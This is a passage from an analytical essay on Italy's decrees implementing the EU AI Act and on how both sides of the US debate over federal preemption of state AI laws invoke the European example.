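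The new Article 437-bis of the criminal code is more contentious. Studio Cataldi reports that it sets a prison term of one to five years for failing to adopt the safety or human oversight measures required for high-risk systems, if this endangers people's lives or safety. Companies can be liable too. *Sull’AI l’Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech* (2026), a Zazoom news summary, reports that the criminal penalties worried large technology companies.

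Italy can answer that it is punishing violations of EU duties, and that the Act leaves penalties to member states. A company could reply that prison comes on top of fines that EU lawmakers carefully limited, and that the state may not punish it twice for the same conduct. Italy's argument seems stronger, since EU law often relies on national criminal law for enforcement. Either way, the new crime may have little effect on providers of stand-alone systems until the Act's high-risk duties apply to them in December 2027.

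The work rules look permissible under the AI Act. The June draft voided dismissals decided solely by automated processing. Jones Day's *Italy's AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026) advised employers that they might have to explain an AI system's role in such decisions and the main parameters it considered. These duties fall on employers, so Article 2(11) allows them.

Decree 179 confirms the roles of AgID and the ACN, so it leaves the old conflict over their independence open. But it gives the independent data protection authority oversight of biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, as Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) explains. Government pressure on a regulator would be especially worrying in these areas.

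### National differences in enforcement

Italy's decrees mostly put the AI Act into effect, as national AI laws now commonly do. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the Act. Schrepel concludes that national rules now strain the single market less than their enforcement does. The count probably understates the shift, because it starts three years before the Act became law. But it doesn't measure how much each law matters, and one strict law in a large country could disrupt the market more than a dozen that only name authorities.

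The state of enforcement supports Schrepel's conclusion. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025. By noze's count, only Denmark, Italy and Finland had national implementing laws in force in June 2026, while Malta had used secondary legislation. Germany plans to give most supervision to its existing network regulator, and Spain to a specialized agency with its own funding. Italy has forbidden additional public spending on its system, and Bokszczanin-Gołaś fears that enforcement there will be largely symbolic. The June draft set Italy's maximum fines below the European ceilings, according to noze, even as the government was preparing prison terms for the worst cases.

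## How both sides of the US preemption debate use the European example

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so states have written their own AI laws. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to override those laws, and both they and their opponents have cited Europe.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2024 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium", a pause in AI regulation while lawmakers learned about the technology. The same month, Colorado adopted a broad law on high-risk AI. It required developers of systems used in hiring, housing, health care and similar fields to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but later asked Congress to override it.

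A year later Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it for the Senate. The bill could pass with a simple majority only if each provision directly concerned the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to pause their AI laws. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* stressed that the program was optional and spared laws that were not specific to AI, such as general privacy laws. This did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared for her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. On July 1, 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to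 remove the provision.

In December 2025 Trump tried to preempt state AI laws by executive order. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state laws. An executive order can't do this alone, because it instructs federal agencies and doesn't make law that binds the states. Trump therefore told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

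The White House published a framework for a federal law in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have displaced some state AI laws for three years, but not those on how people use or deploy AI. Capitol Releases reported that the two narrowed the preemption further before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new federal official. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, names three state laws the bill would displace, one each from California, New York and Illinois.

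Congress has not passed the bill, which was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI bill must also survive a possible veto from a president who wants light regulation.

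### Europe as a warning

Cruz's argument for the moratorium relied heavily on Europe's record with the internet. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation in June 2025 that the United States chose a "light-touch" approach in the 1990s and Europe a "heavy-handed" one. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz later said that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. Cruz attributed the gap to shale energy and tech, and said that Europe's insistence on prior approval had "killed the tech industry" there.

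Adam Thierer, who wrote the 2024 R Street proposal, warned a House subcommittee on September 18, 2025 that many states were "importing European-style technocratic regulatory policies" (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He said the result could be costlier and more confusing than the European original, because each state would do it differently.

Some states borrowed from Europe. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, gives Colorado as an example in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025), because its law required annual impact assessments. Like the AI Act, Colorado's law also singled out high-risk systems and divided duties between developers and deployers. Heather saw European influence in California, Texas and Virginia as well. But most state bills did not resemble Colorado's law. Amba Kak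 of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of large tech companies, told a House hearing in May 2025 that about half of the state bills concerned deepfakes. The ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing either kind of law.

It is harder to show that regulation caused Europe's lag. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply, so it can't explain a gap that opened over thirty years. Cruz was talking about earlier rules, but the EU's best-known digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, when American companies already dominated the internet. Gross (2025), in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, asked two law professors about the cause of the lag. Peter Salib thought the AI Act was one factor and saw it as part of a long European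 preference for privacy and transparency that had "serious costs" for innovation. Stavros Gadinis thought Europe's weaker tech labor market and shortage of finance mattered more.

Heather told the hearing that the Draghi report, a study of European competitiveness requested by EU officials, blamed burdensome regulation. But in written testimony, Heather cited a second cause from the report, a lack of investment capacity. Regulation probably did hurt competitiveness, but neither Cruz nor Heather shows how much.

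Even if European rules are harmful, that is an objection to their content, whereas preemption determines who makes the rules. Congress could pass European-style rules itself, and preemption would then keep any state from escaping them. A state could also pass a light law that critics of the European rules would not object to. Thierer's proposal deals with this problem better than the moratorium did, because it targets particular kinds of rules. Under it, Congress would preempt state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate AI in policing, schools and elections.

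Thierer rejects the content of Europe's rules, but he would divide power between central and local governments much as the AI Act does. The EU also largely prevents member states from setting their own duties for AI developers, while leaving them more room to regulate how employers and police use AI.

### Europe as a precedent for one rulebook

Few American politicians openly recommend Europe's structure. Heather came close at the May 2025 hearing. According to the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), Heather said the EU exists to create a single market and so prevent its members from "creating a patchwork of laws". Gross reported this as explaining why the EU had passed the AI Act, but in the record Heather was talking about the EU in general and went on to attack the Act.

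*US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Heather saying at the same hearing that "we should not be like Europe" and that the country should stop patchworks at home and abroad. These positions are consistent because Heather objects to what the EU's rules require but agrees with the EU that a large market should have a single set of rules.

In *The executive order that proved Brussels right*, Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that Trump's order complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and the burden on start-ups. EU lawmakers had justified the AI Act in much the same way. Scannell concludes that American officials have conceded the need for uniform rules, so they can still criticize what the EU requires but not its decision to centralize.

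The point is fair, but narrower than the article's title suggests. The administration conceded only that any AI rules should be the same everywhere, not that there should be many. Scannell also argues that AI pushes governments toward central control because it works across borders. The evidence for this is thin. The Senate had just rejected central control almost unanimously, and American AI companies grew into the world's largest while states were free to regulate them.

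Another weakness of the precedent, which supporters of preemption rarely mention, is that 27 national administrations enforce much of Europe's single rulebook. Heather complained at the hearing that national authorities had applied the GDPR unevenly, and the AI Act may well have the same problem. If Congress gave enforcement to one federal agency, American companies could face more uniform enforcement than European companies do.

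### Europe as proof that companies can cope

Opponents of preemption use Europe to answer the complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, say in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that this complaint "rings hollow". They argue that AI companies are among the world's most valuable and already comply with different rules around the world, including the EU's laws on AI and data privacy. Sanders and Schneier call those laws "substantially more onerous" than anything the states had adopted. They add that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have managed to cope with local regulation.

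This shows that large companies can afford compliance departments. But when the article appeared in December 2025, they had little experience complying with the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only four months, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The GDPR is better evidence, since companies had been subject to it for seven years.

The larger problem is that complying with fifty lighter laws can cost more than complying with one demanding law. Suppose the European law costs a company $10 million, and each of fifty state laws costs $500,000 because its definitions and forms are different. The state laws then cost $25 million in total. The EU passed the AI Act partly to spare companies this kind of cost, so the Act is an odd example to use in defense of fifty separate laws.

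The comparison with other industries has a similar flaw, since those industries cope with local regulation partly because Congress has limited it. Thierer lists food and drug safety among the fields where Congress has already preempted some state rules. Federal law also keeps states from setting their own safety standards for new cars on anything a federal standard covers.

How much a patchwork of state laws costs companies depends on how the laws differ. If one state requires an annual audit and another requires one every two years, a company can audit annually and satisfy both. Complying is harder if the states define "high-risk" differently, because the company must then work out which of its products each law covers. The worst case is a real contradiction, where obeying one law means breaking another, but supporters of preemption have given few examples.

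Thierer makes two complaints that partly undercut each other. He says companies will face dozens of conflicting standards, but also that California or New York will in effect set the standard for everyone, because companies will follow the strictest large state. If the second is true, companies will have something close to a single rulebook. The remaining objection, that voters in Texas had no say in it, is serious but has little to do with the cost of compliance.

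Heather told the House hearing that large companies can find ways to meet different countries' rules, while small and medium-sized ones get locked out of markets. Differences between state laws probably have the same effect. Sanders and Schneier's argument is therefore strongest for laws that cover only the developers of the most advanced models, and weakest for laws like Colorado's, which also covered smaller companies.

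### Europe as a case for replacing what Congress removes

At the May 2025 hearing, Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but still opposed the moratorium. She said Europe's tech laws were imperfect, but "at least they had the guts to do something". Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in a statement that Republicans wanted to stop states from enforcing their laws without having a national bill ready to replace them. Scannell writes that the EU built a "regulatory floor" that member states can't go below, while Trump's order aims to set a "regulatory ceiling" that states can't exceed.

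Scannell is right that the EU enacted protections when it displaced national law. A job applicant in Italy will have rights under the AI Act once the high-risk duties apply, whereas the moratorium would have blocked Colorado's law without giving applicants there anything in its place. But for providers of high-risk systems, the Act is a ceiling as well as a floor. Scannell notes that member states can add requirements "in some areas", but contrasting a floor with a ceiling leaves out how much they can't add. Italy can't impose extra design requirements on hiring software, just as Colorado couldn't have under a federal ceiling.

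Scannell's contrast is weakest for the many systems on which the Act imposes almost no duties. If the broad reading of the Act is right and a member state can't restrict tenant-ranking software, a tenant there would depend on general laws, such as those against discrimination, much as an American tenant would have under the moratorium. The Commission can fill some of these gaps by adding new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the list already covers. On the narrower reading, the member state could restrict the software, and the contrast would be stronger.

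The EU has a temporary version of the same problem, because its duties on hiring software don't apply until December 2027 and member states probably can't impose their own on the software's providers in the meantime. This delay differs from the American moratorium because the EU has already written the rules and set a date for them to apply.

Supporters of the moratorium denied that it would leave people unprotected. Thierer told the May hearing that existing laws on civil rights and deceptive practices already covered many harms from AI, and cited the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said the same about that state's laws. Such laws do cover a lender that uses AI to discriminate, but the argument is less convincing for duties that no general law imposes, such as publishing a plan to prevent an advanced model from causing a catastrophe.

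Thierer's favorite precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress barred certain state taxes on the internet. Congress put no federal tax in their place, so it has preempted state law before without a substitute. But barring a state from enforcing a safety rule leaves its residents exposed to the risk, whereas barring a tax reduces the state's revenue.

This argument seems to have influenced legislation more than the others. A year after attacking the moratorium, Trahan co-sponsored a bill that would preempt state rules and, in return, impose federal duties on the largest developers. Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bargain is similar to the EU's in that states give up some of their power and the central government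 regulates in their place, though there is no sign that the sponsors took the idea from Brussels.

### Differences that limit the comparison

The EU's member states had a say in giving up their power. Their governments voted on the AI Act in the Council, and even a government that was outvoted could bargain over the text first. American state governments have no vote in Congress. Senators represent a state's voters, not its governor or legislature, so Congress can override a state law even if every governor objects. Scannell sees an even larger gap between the EU process and the executive order, since Trump issued the order after Congress had refused to act.

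The AI Act also has no end date. EU lawmakers can amend it, as they did in 2026, but if they do nothing, its limits on national rules remain. The House moratorium would have ended after ten years and the preemption in the June 2026 draft after three. In theory, those end dates give Congress a deadline to write something better. Obernolte told the May 2025 hearing that no one wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that months would be preferable. But Congress first passed the internet tax ban for three years, then kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

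Finally, the two systems have opposite defaults when the central lawmaker has not addressed a particular use of AI. An American state law stands unless Congress displaces it or a court finds that it violates the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate trade too heavily. In Europe, the AI Act may displace a national rule even where the Act imposes no duty. An American company that wants to escape tenant-screening rules in several states may therefore need a new act of Congress, while a European competitor may need only a favorable interpretation of the 2024 AI Act.
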